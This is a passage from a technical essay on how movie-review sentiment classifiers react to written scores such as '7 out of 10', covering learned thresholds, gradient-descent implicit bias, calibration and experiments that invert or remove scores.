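The difference matters once there is other text for the score to compete with. Suppose the prose of a review contributes −7 and the score's log-odds simply add to it. Changing "4 out of 10" to "5 out of 10" moves the total from −7.5 to −5.3, and the review stays negative. Changing 6 to 7 moves it from −2.4 to +3.1, and the probability of a positive label jumps from 0.08 to 0.96. In that review the threshold would be 7, even though the threshold for the bare string is 5. (The addition is only an illustration, and the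 blogger's own results with extra words show that it can fail.)

The model's output stops rising above a score of 7. A 10 gets the same output as a 7, and 8 and 9 get slightly lower ones. Because the post rounds the probability for 9 to four decimal places, its log-odds could be anywhere from 8.3 to 8.8, but that whole range is below the log-odds for 7. Any of these scores is enough for a near-certain positive classification, so the output isn't useful for telling whether someone liked a film or loved it.

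The model's outputs for the lowest scores are out of order. It labels "0 out of 10" weakly positive and gives it a higher output than 1, 2, 3 or 4. The output is lowest for 2 and rises by only 0.02 from 3 to 4.

The model's outputs span 11.0 units of log-odds, and the three steps from 4 to 7 cover 10.6 of them. This is close to a switch between two levels rather than a graded reading, although 5 and 6 have their own outputs in between.

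### The same numerators out of five

The model gives different outputs to equivalent scores on different scales, so it does not divide the numerator by the scale. Its outputs for "3 out of 5" and "6 out of 10" are 5.0 units apart, and those for "4 out of 5" and "8 out of 10" are 9.7 apart. It labels "4 out of 5" negative but gives "8 out of 10" as positive an output as a score can get.

Strings with the same numerator, by contrast, get almost the same output whatever the scale. The two lists differ by between 0.07 and 0.14 at each of the six numerators they share, and they have the same irregularities, with 0 too high, 2 lowest, and 3 and 4 nearly tied. This is the numerator-only rule described in the previous section. Because of it, 4 out of 5 gets a probability of 0.41 and 5 out of 10 gets 0.85, although 4 out of 5 is a much better score.

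The small remaining difference is in the right direction, since "out of 5" always comes out slightly higher than "out of 10". But if the model were dividing by the scale, the gap would be zero at 0, the worst score on either scale, and large at 5, which is full marks on one and half marks on the other. The gap is 0.07 at both scores. A slight general association of the final "5" with positive reviews, or of "10" with negative ones, would explain the pattern just as well.

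The model labels both "5 out of 5" and "5 out of 10" positive, so it has not recognised full marks. "4 out of 4" would be a better test, but the blogger didn't try it. On this evidence, the model would probably label it negative.

Training on IMDb reviews would rarely have penalised this error, since most scores in those reviews are probably out of ten. The network may still represent the scale, because the experiment shows only that the scale has little influence on the output.

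### What "only", "stars" and an exclamation mark do

The blogger then tried three additions to the five-point strings. Each cell below gives the new probability and the change in log-odds from the plain string.

| Numerator | Plain string | With "!" at the end | With "stars" at the end | With "Only" in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.74 (+0.8) | 0.72 (+0.7) | 0.02 (−3.9) |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.68 (+0.8) | 0.65 (+0.7) | 0.02 (−3.6) |
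| 2 | 0.33 | 0.49 (+0.7) | 0.49 (+0.7) | 0.02 (−3.2) |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.57 (+0.7) | 0.56 (+0.6) | 0.02 (−3.6) |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.56 (+0.6) | 0.56 (+0.6) | 0.02 (−3.6) |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.91 (+0.5) | 0.90 (+0.4) | 0.55 (−1.6) |

Adding an exclamation mark turns "1 out of 5", "3 out of 5" and "4 out of 5" positive. The mark seems to raise the model's output whatever it follows. The blogger considers the upward shift sensible, and for "5 out of 5!" it is. But the output rises more for "0 out of 5!", even though someone who writes that is presumably angrier than someone who leaves the exclamation mark out.

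The effect of "stars" is within 0.1 of the exclamation mark's at every score. The blogger guesses that the word appeared mostly in positive reviews, but admits that the match could be a coincidence. Part of the effect may also come from having any extra token at the end. Putting a full stop or a neutral word in the same place would have tested that.

"Only" has a much larger effect. It lowers the model's output for scores from 0 to 4 by 3.2 to 3.9 units, leaving each with a probability of about 0.02, so the odd ordering of the lowest scores nearly disappears. It lowers the output for 5 by just 1.6 units. If "only" made a fixed contribution of about −3.6, "Only 5 out of 5" would have a probability of 0.14, but it has 0.55. The effects of words and scores therefore don't simply add, so summing values from a table of scores and a table of words would not predict this model's response to a whole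 review.

The post doesn't mention that fastai's tokenizer lowercases text and puts a separate marker before any word that had a capital. "Only 3 out of 5" therefore differs from "3 out of 5" by two tokens, the word and the marker. Nearly every real review begins with a capitalised word, so the marker may make the string look more like an ordinary review. The blogger did not try a lower-case "only", so the −3.6 could include some of that effect.

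### Do rare scores explain the oddities?

The blogger attributes the strange results to how few people give such scores, which leaves the model little chance to learn what they mean. This is plausible for 0, since IMDb doesn't accept a rating of 0 and the string would appear only when a reviewer wrote it in protest or was discussing something else.

This explanation is less convincing for 1. Any user can give a film 1 out of 10, and it is the natural choice for someone who hated it. Perhaps the cause is that the digit has many other uses, such as "number 1" or "1 out of 10 people", most of which aren't complaints. Counting the strings in the training reviews under each label would do much to settle this and would take a few lines of code.

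Rarity is a poor explanation for the model's result on "4 out of 5", because five-point ratings are common. A model that ignores the scale would call "4 out of 5" negative no matter how often it had seen that rating, as long as "4 out of 10" was more common.

The scores 5 and 6 fall in the label gap. The model may have learned its response to "5 out of 10" from reviews that award 5 out of 5, since it barely distinguishes the two. It had no similar source for 6, and hardly any labelled reviews can have had "6 out of 10" as their verdict. Even so, its output for 6 is +4.57, between those for 5 and 7. This would be expected if the embedding of 6 lies between its neighbours and the network interpolates, but one number from one model is weak evidence.

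Short reviews were also rare in the training data, and that probably matters more. The blogger tried some plain sentences too, and most of them came out positive whatever they said. "I hated the movie" got 0.69, "I disliked the movie" 0.76, and "I cannot believe how bad the movie is" 0.55. "I liked most of it, but not all of it" got 0.99, but the same sentence with "hated" in place of "liked" still got 0.95.

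In the fastai forum thread *URLs.IMDB => xxpad xxpad xxpad xxpad xxpad xxpad xxpad* (xxpad is fastai's padding marker), a user with the same problem measured the length of the reviews. The shortest negative review had 10 words and the shortest positive one had 12, whereas "3 out of 10" has four. The user also found that the classifier did much better on two-sentence reviews.

Users were still running into this in 2023, when michalparkola reported in *Book Ch 1* that the classifier called obviously negative reviews positive. Another user replied that they had tried to fix this by adding about 200 short negative phrases to the training data. Afterwards, the model gave "This movie is boring." a 0.002 probability of being positive and "I don't recommend this movie." a probability of 0.44. The first result is not surprising, because the added phrases were paraphrases of sentences like "The movie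 was boring". The reply gives no figures from before the change, so it is weak evidence that the model lacked short examples.

If short texts lean positive, zero log-odds is not the neutral point for a bare score. "I hated the movie" comes to +0.8, and every score from 0 to 4 is below that. The post has no result for "out of 10" without a number, which would have shown where the neutral point is. If it were around +4.5, the curve would be close to symmetrical: low scores would lower the output by about 5 units, high scores would raise it by about 5, and 6 would make no difference. The +4.5 is a guess, but it shows how much of the apparent threshold at 5 could come from the length of the input. The sizes of the steps between scores are safer to interpret, because all eleven strings have the same length.

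### Other runs and other models

Training a network involves random choices, so the same code produces a different model each time. The sentence "I really liked that movie!" has a 0.9959 probability of being positive in fastai's book and 0.9908 in its documentation, a difference of 0.8 in log-odds, presumably because the figures come from separate runs.

Results for short negative texts vary much more. In the forum thread about padding, the first user's model classified "stupid movie", "bad movie" and "worst movie" as positive. A second user trained the classifier with the same code on their own computer, and it classified all the short negative reviews as negative. A copy trained on Google's servers classified them all as positive, as did a rerun on the original computer. Accuracy on full reviews was about the same as in the documentation. In *Sentiment analysis accuracy*, Rajarshi1 likewise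 describes a model with 92% accuracy that did badly on handmade examples. But *FastAI Quickstart* records a November 2022 run with 92.4% accuracy that classified short sentences with "like" and "hated" more or less as expected.

With swings of that size, another run of the blogger's experiment could easily shift the whole curve and change the label of every score below 5. The step of 5.6 between 6 and 7 is harder to dismiss as chance. So is the match between the two scales, since both lists appear to come from one trained model, but neither the step nor the match has an error bar.

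Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) tested a different model on full reviews in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. They fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 IMDb reviews and altered the written scores in 100 others. Replacing each score with 10 minus its value changed the predicted label in 34% of the 100 reviews. This confirms that AWD-LSTM is not the only model that relies on written scores. It also suggests that prose can outweigh a score. If the jump of more than 10 units between 4 and 7 were the same in full reviews, inverting the scores should change more than a third of the labels, unless the prose had an even larger effect. The test did not measure how BERT's output changes from one score to the next, so it doesn't establish whether BERT has the same steps.

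Newer models could well have a different curve, because they are trained on far more text before fine-tuning, including many short reviews and scores on other scales. The fine-tuning data has changed less. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) tests a fine-tuning method on the same IMDb reviews, with the same gap between 4 and 7. Tokenization can also affect whether a model responds to the individual numbers in a score. *Classifier Language Models* (2025) describes a method that combines tokens to suit a classification task. On movie reviews, the combined tokens include "7 out of 10", "2/10" and "10/10". A classifier that received "4 out of 5" as one token would have no separate 4 to respond to.

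## Why the learned threshold is sharp and what decides where it falls

A toy model with one input can reproduce most of this behaviour. Let r be the written score out of ten, and let the log-odds of a positive label be

w × (r − t)

where t is the score at which the log-odds are zero and w is the change in log-odds per point. Suppose the training reviews have written scores of 1 to 4, all labelled negative, and 7 to 10, all labelled positive, as the IMDb cut points would give. Any t between 4 and 7 classifies every review correctly.

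| Settings | P(positive) at 4 | at 5 | at 6 | at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 3, t = 5.5 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| w = 3, t = 4.7 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| w = 1, t = 5.5 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| w = 0.2, t = 5.5 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

All four versions classify every training score correctly. With t = 5.5, "5/10" is negative, and with t = 4.7 it is positive with a probability of 0.71. The training labels don't determine which classification of "5/10" is right.

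The label changes between 5 and 6 in three of the rows, including the last, where the probability rises by only 0.05. A classifier with two labels has to switch somewhere, even if its probability changes gradually. The rise of 0.64 in the first row, however, comes from the size of w, which the model learns.

### Why w grows

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which for each example is −ln of the probability the model gives to the correct label. With w = 3 and t = 5.5, a review rated 4 has a 0.989 probability of its correct label and a loss of 0.011. Doubling w to 6 cuts the loss to 0.00012. As long as some t separates the two groups, increasing w always lowers the loss further, because the loss reaches zero only at infinite log-odds.

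The loss also pushes t towards the middle of the gap. At t = 4.7 and w = 3, the model's error is 0.109 on a review rated 4 and 0.001 on one rated 7, so the 4s push t upwards about a hundred times as hard as the 7s push it down. The two balance at 5.5 if there are equally many of each. Reviews rated 1 or 10 have almost no influence, since their errors are thousands of times smaller than those on the 4s and 7s. If there are twice as many 4s as 7s, the balance point at w = 3 is about 5.6, and it moves closer to 5.5 as w grows.

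Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general version for linear models. On data that a linear model can separate, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Their direction, meaning their sizes relative to one another, approaches the one with the widest margin, which leaves the most room between the boundary and the nearest examples. (The theorem is for models without a constant term. Adding one in the usual way can shift the answer slightly, but in this toy model it is still 5.5.)

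In the toy model, w grows as two thirds of the natural logarithm of the number of training steps, so reaching w = 6 takes about 90 times as many steps as reaching w = 3. The approach to the widest margin is just as slow, so a real training run could easily stop with t some way from the middle.

### From the toy model to a deep network

Deep networks show much the same growth in confidence. Soudry and colleagues measured an image classifier after 50 passes over its training data and again after 4,000. Between the two measurements, the size of the weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the network had become far more confident in the mistakes it still made.

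A deep network's threshold need not fall halfway between 4 and 7, because the network can stretch or bend the line of scores before it draws a boundary. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, showed that in a class of deep networks, the margin relative to the size of the weights tends to keep growing after the network has fitted every training example. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended the result to a broader class that includes networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Both results concern the margin relative to all of a network's weights, so they do not imply a midpoint on the line of scores. They also show only that training approaches a point that satisfies the standard conditions for an optimum, which may not be the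 best one.

The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, also matters. Language models are usually trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, found that Adam first approaches the widest margin with weight size measured by the largest single weight, and only much later reaches the widest margin under the ordinary Euclidean measure. With one score as the only input, both measures put t at 5.5. They differ when there are several clues. For example, if the signal from the score is three times as large as the signal from the prose in every training review, the Euclidean margin gives the score nine times the influence of the prose, and the largest-weight margin gives it three times.

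Other training choices can also change the outcome. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that Adam can end up with a different margin when it processes one example at a time instead of the whole dataset. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved that in linear networks with more than two layers, trained at a constant learning rate, there is no single margin that Adam maximizes in every run. The direction it settles on can depend on the starting weights. These results describe simplified networks after unlimited training, but they give reason to doubt that the learned threshold sits at 5.5 by default.

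In practice, several things stop w from growing. The simplest is regularization, a penalty on large weights. If we add a penalty of (λ/2)w² to the toy model's loss on the 4s and 7s, λ = 0.01 gives w = 2.7 and λ = 0.001 gives w = 4.0. With t = 5.5, the probability for "5/10" is then 0.21 and 0.12, respectively.

Stopping early has a similar effect. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares it with an L2 penalty in linear models that have more parameters than examples and some randomness in the labels. When the stopping time and penalty strength are matched, the weights from one method are never more than about 3.4 times as large as those from the other, and their directions differ by at most 45 degrees. If training stops at the right moment, the model's probabilities approach the true ones as data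 accumulates, whereas training to the end leaves an error that more data doesn't remove. The proof uses the true model to choose the stopping time. Since the true model is unknown in practice, the proof shows that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it.

Contradictory examples also limit how large w grows, at least in a model too simple to memorize them. If 1% of the training reviews containing "7/10" were labelled negative, perhaps because the reviewer was quoting the site's average, the best predicted probability of a positive label for that string would be 0.99, or log-odds of 4.6. A large network can often use the rest of each review to fit the exceptions, and then w keeps growing.

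### Three ways to read the score

The toy model assumes that the classifier reads the score as a position on a number line. The output for 5 is then a third of the way from the output for 4 to the output for 7, the output for 6 is two thirds of the way, and the output keeps changing at the same rate below 4 and above 7. Some studies of number embeddings suggest that the line is logarithmic. If so, the midpoint between 4 and 7 is √(4 × 7), or about 5.3, instead of 5.5, which makes 6 more clearly positive and 5 less clearly negative.

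Alternatively, each number could have its own independent weight. A negative label on a review with "4/10" then lowers the weight for 4 but doesn't change the weight for 5. The solution with the widest margin gives every labelled score a weight of the same size, negative for 1 to 4 and positive for 7 to 10, so the curve is flat within each of those ranges. The weights for 5 and 6 stay near zero, so those scores add almost nothing to the rest of the text. Before training converges, scores that appear more often have stronger weights. This would fit the explanation in *FastAI Course, Part II, Lesson 1 and sentiment analysis* that the model had seen too few of the odd ones.

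A third possibility is that the classifier treats a number as a blend of the numbers it resembles. Suppose each labelled score shifts the output for that score by one unit, for the scores next to it by half a unit, for those two away by a quarter, and so on, with negative scores shifting it down and positive ones up. For 5, the negative scores contribute −0.94 and the positive ones +0.47, for a total of −0.47. The total is +0.47 for 6, −1.64 for 4 and +1.64 for 7. The output rises gradually between 4 and 7 and is nearly flat outside that range, but it moves back towards zero at the ends of the scale, where scores have fewer neighbours.

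The table compares these predictions with the measured curve for "x out of 10". All the rows have the same outputs at 4 and 7. The measured row shows each log-odds value minus 4.8, so that the rows line up.

| Reading | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number line | −19.5 | −15.9 | −5.3 | −1.8 | +1.8 | +5.3 | +15.9 |
| Separate weights | 0 | −5.3 | −5.3 | 0 | 0 | +5.3 | +5.3 |
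| Similarity | −3.0 | −6.0 | −5.3 | −1.5 | +1.5 | +5.3 | +6.0 |
| Measured, minus 4.8 | −4.7 | −5.0 | −5.3 | −3.1 | −0.3 | +5.3 | +5.3 |

A straight number line is wrong outside the gap between 5 and 6. It predicts a large difference between a 7 and a 10, but the model shows none. A network could flatten the ends of the line, but then the line would explain little there. Separate weights account for the flat stretches but not for the 2.9 units between 5 and 6. They also put "0 out of 10" at zero, while the model treats it much like the other low scores.

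Similarity best predicts the overall shape. It also predicts that the output is lowest at 2 and higher at 0 than at 1, which the blogger found and considered strange. I think this match is weak evidence, though, because the halving rule is arbitrary and the measured differences among the low scores are small.

None of the three readings is accurate at both 5 and 6. Separate weights are within 0.3 units at 6 but off by 3.1 at 5, and the other two readings are 1.3 to 2.1 units too high at both scores. The model's jump from 6 to 7 is larger than any of the three predicts. Perhaps middling scores appear more often in negative reviews ("I'd have given it a 6 if it had ended sooner"), but nobody has published a count.

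Real models may also mix the readings. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* found that models' similarity judgements partly followed edit distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one number into another. Any two different digits are one edit apart, so by that measure 5 is as far from 4 as from 9. The more a classifier relies on edit distance, the more it will behave as if each digit had a separate weight.

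### How the prose moves the threshold

A review contains more than its score. Let b be the log-odds contributed by everything else in the text, so that the total is

w × (r − t) + b

This is zero when r = t − b/w. With w = 3 and t = 5.5, praise with b = 3 lowers the threshold by one point to 4.5, and "5/10" becomes positive. Criticism with b = −3 raises it to 6.5, and "6/10" becomes negative. A measured threshold therefore applies only to the text in which it was measured.

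The ratio b/w sets the size of the shift. If w were 1, the same praise would move the threshold by three points. But multiplying w and b by the same factor leaves the threshold where it was and only makes the jump steeper. Further training can therefore make a classifier more confident without changing any of its labels.

A test on bare strings can't separate t from b either. Between scores of 4 and 7, the measured curve rises an average of 3.5 units per point. A straight line through the curve at those two scores crosses zero at about 4.1. This could mean that t is 4.1 and the rest of the string is neutral, but it could equally mean that t is 5.5 and the shortness of the text adds 4.8 units. The formula is also only approximate, because the effects of words and scores in that model did not simply add.

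Reviews with mixed feelings help narrow the range where the threshold can fall during training. If some reviews rated 7 have prose worth −3 and some rated 4 have prose worth +3, then with w = 3 the model labels them all correctly only if t is between 5 and 6, rather than anywhere between 4 and 7. A dataset of only highly polarized reviews would constrain t less.

### Equal accuracy, different thresholds

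Any remaining freedom in where the threshold falls is a case of underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it could return many different models with similar accuracy on held-out data. One of the paper's examples is an epidemic model fitted to the first weeks of an outbreak. Early case counts determine only how fast infections grow, and many combinations of transmission rate and illness duration produce the same growth. Models with different combinations fit the early data about equally well but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

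The same situation arises with written scores because the IMDb test set, like the training set, omits reviews rated 5 and 6. A classifier that calls "5/10" positive can therefore have the same test accuracy as one that calls it negative. Choosing the more accurate of two training runs would not reliably select the one with the more sensible threshold.

D'Amour and colleagues tested this on language models by fine-tuning five pretrained copies of BERT, 20 times each, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs for each copy differed only in the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. Accuracy on the standard test stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, but it varied far more on most of the tests designed to expose weaknesses. On one of these, a test of numerical reasoning, the models' ranking had a correlation of only 0.18 with their ranking on ordinary validation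 data. Part of the variation came from differences between the pretrained copies. The study did not involve ratings, but it shows that two models can handle numbers differently even when their accuracy on the standard test is about the same.

Sentiment models look steadier in more recent work. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the larger version of RoBERTa with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On the two-way Stanford Sentiment Treebank, accuracy averaged 95.7%, and any two runs gave the same label to an average of 98.1% of the examples. Agreement was only about 68% on a task that required choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event.

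The 98.1% probably overstates how well the runs would agree on "6/10", because that dataset also leaves out its neutral examples, which are the most likely to divide the models. *Persuasion Index* (2026) hints at what such division looks like. Its ten runs of RoBERTa on one dataset had nearly the same accuracy (0.510, with a standard deviation of 0.022) but found very different shares of the positive examples (0.590, with a standard deviation of 0.256). The runs drew the line between the labels in different places. However, that accuracy is close to guessing, and models that have learned so little may vary for other reasons.

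### What the probabilities mean inside the gap

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 90% of the predictions it makes with a probability of 0.9 are correct. A classifier can be calibrated even if its probability of a positive label rises steeply between 4 and 7, because every IMDb review rated 4 is labelled negative and every one rated 7 is labelled positive. Probabilities that go from 0.01 to 0.99 over those three points match the labels closely.

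The measured probability of 0.99996 for "7 out of 10" is harder to justify. It implies one negative review in 25,000, but the IMDb training set probably has only a little over 2,000 reviews with any rating string, too few to observe such a frequency. The probability gets this high because w keeps growing when no training examples limit it.

According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), badly calibrated neural networks are usually overconfident. But a fine-tuned model's outputs need not be sharp and overconfident. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, remain overconfident, while fine-tuning on labelled examples gives better calibration. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*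 (2026), fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters to predict users' likes reduced the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy to 0.0056, on a scale from 0 to 1.

But calibration is averaged over a test set, so a test set without middling reviews can't show how a model treats them. In *Why do these classification results look so polarized?*, the Hugging Face user const7 gave a two-way sentiment model sentences that express no opinion. It labelled "Where are you going?" negative with a probability of 0.97, and "What is the name of the repository ?" negative with 0.999. The same model gave "We hope you don't hate it." a probability of 0.53, so it could give uncertain answers. A classifier could likewise be perfectly calibrated on the IMDb test set and still give "6/10" almost any probability.

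## What happens when the written score contradicts the review

In most reviews the written score and the prose agree, so a classifier can get the label right from either one. To test how much IMDb classifiers rely on the score, two groups changed it to contradict the prose and left the prose alone. Both found that this changed the label for some reviews. The group that measured how often this happens found that the prose usually outweighed the score.

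### The smallest edit that changes the label

In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) built MiCE, a program that searches for a small, fluent edit that changes a classifier's prediction. Their aim was not to study scores. Such a counterfactual edit works as an explanation because if changing one phrase changes the label, the prediction depended on that phrase.

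MiCE has two stages. In the first, it blanks out the words the classifier is most sensitive to and trains an editor, a version of the language model T5, to fill the blanks with text that suits a given label. In the second, the editor receives a new review marked with the opposite label. MiCE blanks out some of the words, collects 15 proposed replacements and runs each through the classifier. It searches for the smallest share of blanked words, up to 55%, that lets a replacement change the classifier's label, and stops once one does.

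The classifier, RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on the IMDb reviews, had 95.9% test accuracy. MiCE changed its label on all 5,000 reviews tried, with edits that averaged 18.5% of a review's length in words. One review praised a wartime film's "outstanding acting abilities", called it "a fun, stylized movie" and ended with 7/10. Changing only the score, to 4/10, made the prediction negative.

To see whether this was a pattern, Ross and colleagues took the 902 reviews that MiCE had flipped by changing at most 5% of the words. They compared how often MiCE removed or inserted each token with how often that token occurred in the original reviews. These were the most over-represented tokens:

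| Change of label | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Positive to negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |
| Negative to positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |

Nine of the 20 entries are numbers, and all nine changes are in the expected direction. But the ranking measures over-representation, which favours rare tokens, so "10/10" could top a list even if it appeared in only a few edits. Ross and colleagues don't report how many of the 902 edits changed a score. The edits could also include other changes, because 5% of a typical 230-word review is about 11 words.

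The 902 reviews are not a representative sample either. A score puts a lot of evidence into one short string, while prose spreads it over many words, so reviews that depend on the score need only a small edit and end up in this group. The group mostly excludes reviews whose prose would outweigh any score.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to rewrite IMDb reviews to avoid groups of words such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful" while keeping the opinion the same. BERT's predicted probability changed by an average of only 0.67 percentage points. It should change little if the opinion is the same, but the result does suggest that the evidence in prose is spread across many words, so few predictions depend on a particular adjective.

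### Removing the score and inverting it

Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured how often the score decides the label. Besides inverting the scores in their 100 test reviews, as described earlier, they tried removing the scores and, separately, replacing them with the opposite extreme (1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones). The last column gives the 95% range for a sample of 100.

| Change | Effect on "8/10" in a positive review | Predictions flipped | Range |
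|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the score | No score | 9% | 5–16% |
| Replace it with 10 minus the score | 2/10 | 34% | 25–44% |
| Replace it with the opposite extreme | 1/10 | 38% | 29–48% |

The two replacements differ by four reviews, which could easily be chance, but the difference between removal and either replacement is too large to be chance.

Subtracting the score from 10 is a slightly awkward way to contradict a review, because it turns a 4 into a 6, which falls in the label gap, and a 10 into a 0, which IMDb users can't award. Replacing the score with the opposite extreme is the cleaner test, and even then 62% of the predictions stayed the same. The score still had some effect on those reviews, since Pezeshkpour and colleagues note that the probability of the original label fell, though they don't say by how much.

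A few of the 62 probably couldn't have flipped. The classifier's accuracy on IMDb was 93.2%, so it may have misclassified several of the 100 reviews from the start. If it had called a positive review negative, a score of 1 would only have supported the mistake.

### Why removal changes so much less

Removing a score tests something different from inverting it. Suppose the prose of a review contributes +2 to the log-odds of a positive label and "8/10" contributes +3, for a total of +5 and a probability of 0.99. Removing the score subtracts 3, which leaves +2 and a probability of 0.88, so the label is still positive. Changing the score to "2/10", which contributes −3, subtracts 6 from the original total. That leaves −1 and a probability of 0.27, so the label becomes negative.

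Removing the score flips the label only if the prose alone would lead to the other one, so removal counts the reviews in which the classifier needed the score to reach its original label. Inversion counts the reviews in which a contrary score outweighs the prose, including many that would have kept their original label without any score.

The 9% for removing the score is not far from the classifier's ordinary error rate of 6.8%. Perhaps the classifier misreads the prose in these reviews, and the score had been correcting its predictions. The score would then be useful in about one in eleven of the reviews that contain one.

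If the contributions simply add, the three results divide the 100 reviews roughly as follows:

- In 9, the prose alone gives the other label.
- In another 29, the prose supports the original label, but the most extreme contrary score outweighs it.
- In 62, the prose outweighs even that score.

So the prose of a typical review had more influence on this classifier than any score a reviewer could plausibly write. The margin of error puts that majority between 52% and 71%, and the addition is only an approximation. The split also doesn't show how a single word compares with a score, because it counts all the prose together.

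If about 9% of IMDb reviews contain a rating string, as estimated earlier, the 5,000 reviews in the MiCE experiment included about 450. If RoBERTa-large flipped at the same rates as BERT, changing the score alone would flip 150 to 170 of these, less than a fifth of the 902 small edits. The two experiments are then compatible. MiCE found striking cases because it searched for the easiest way to flip each review, and such cases are a minority even among reviews with a score.

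RoBERTa-large may well have relied on scores to a different degree than BERT did, because it is a larger model and the full IMDb training set has five times as many reviews as BERT was trained on here. More reviews would teach a model more about both scores and prose, so it isn't obvious whether its reliance on scores would rise or fall.

### Is "7 out of 10" enough on its own?

A stronger claim has spread from these findings. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, a Google Research blog post, Filippova and Ebert (2022) write that "7 out of 10" alone is "sufficient to trigger a positive prediction" even if someone rewrites the rest of the review to be negative. They mention this as background and did not test it. In the paper behind the post, which has the same title, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) are a little more careful. They write that BERT classifiers trained on IMDb "largely ignore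 the review text" when it contains a score, and cite two studies in support.

The MiCE paper tested RoBERTa-large, not BERT. It kept the favourable prose and lowered the score, which is the reverse of the blog's example. Ross and colleagues concluded only that the classifier "may ignore the content of the review".

In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid online workers to reverse the opinion in IMDb reviews without making unnecessary changes. Changing the rating was one of eight common kinds of edit. In their example, "one of the worst ever scenes" in a sports film became "one of the wildest", and 3 stars out of 10 became 8. The score and prose still agreed after the rewrite, so the review can't show which of the two a classifier used. BERT trained on 19,000 original reviews classified 93.2% of the original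 test reviews correctly and 88.3% of the rewritten ones, but Kaushik and colleagues didn't report separate results for reviews with scores.

The results for BERT count against the claim as a general rule. If the score alone were enough, replacing it with the opposite extreme should have flipped nearly every correct prediction, but it flipped 38%. The claim may still hold for individual reviews, especially ones with lukewarm prose. The AWD-LSTM model made a near-certain positive prediction from "7 out of 10", but that was the complete review, with no prose to contradict it. Neither of the cited studies ran the direct test, which would be to keep "7 out of 10" and make the prose negative.

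A single token can completely override the prose if the training labels depend on it. Bastings and colleagues inserted invented tokens into copies of real texts and made the copies' labels depend only on those tokens. Adding the copies enlarged each dataset by 20%. BERT then averaged 99.9% accuracy on test texts containing the tokens.

The tokens were chosen at random, so the prose contradicted the label in about half of the added texts. For IMDb, that would mean up to 2,500 reviews training the model to follow the token over the prose. By the rough estimate given earlier, the real IMDb training set has something like a hundred reviews in which a written score and the prose conflict. It therefore gives a classifier far less evidence that the score always overrides the prose.

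It is harder to explain why real scores affect predictions less than the planted actor names in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025). In that experiment, some names were paired with positive reviews and others with negative ones, and only 0.3% of the training reviews contained one. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when the review named an actor paired with positive reviews. When 1% of the training data contained a name, the model misclassified every review whose name was paired with the opposite sentiment. Written scores are probably several times more common than that in IMDb reviews.

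One likely reason is that the model in the actor experiment was worse at classifying prose. It averaged 77% accuracy on ordinary reviews, compared with 93% for the BERT classifier, so a name had weaker evidence from the text to outweigh. A score's influence also depends on the strength of that evidence, so a figure such as 38% applies only to one classifier and one set of reviews.

### Current language models

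No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to cover how current language models handle reviews whose written score contradicts the prose. The percentages above come from a fine-tuned BERT and shouldn't be applied to a large model that follows written instructions. Such a model might detect the conflict and treat the score as a typing error or the praise as sarcasm, while a two-way classifier can output only "positive" or "negative".

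The recent study most similar to MiCE is *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* by Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026). They asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to classify film reviews and then edit each review just enough to change their own answer. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate across the two tasks studied. On film reviews, swapping a few sentiment words was often enough. Kalyvas and colleagues checked whether the edits fell on passages that people had marked as evidence, but did not count changes to written scores.

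*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four current models on the reviews that Kaushik's workers had rewritten. Accuracy was 78% to 90% on reviews rewritten to be positive, compared with 94% to 98% on the other groups of texts. Some negative content apparently survived the rewriting. A low score that a worker forgot to change could lower accuracy in this way, but the published results don't separate out reviews with scores.

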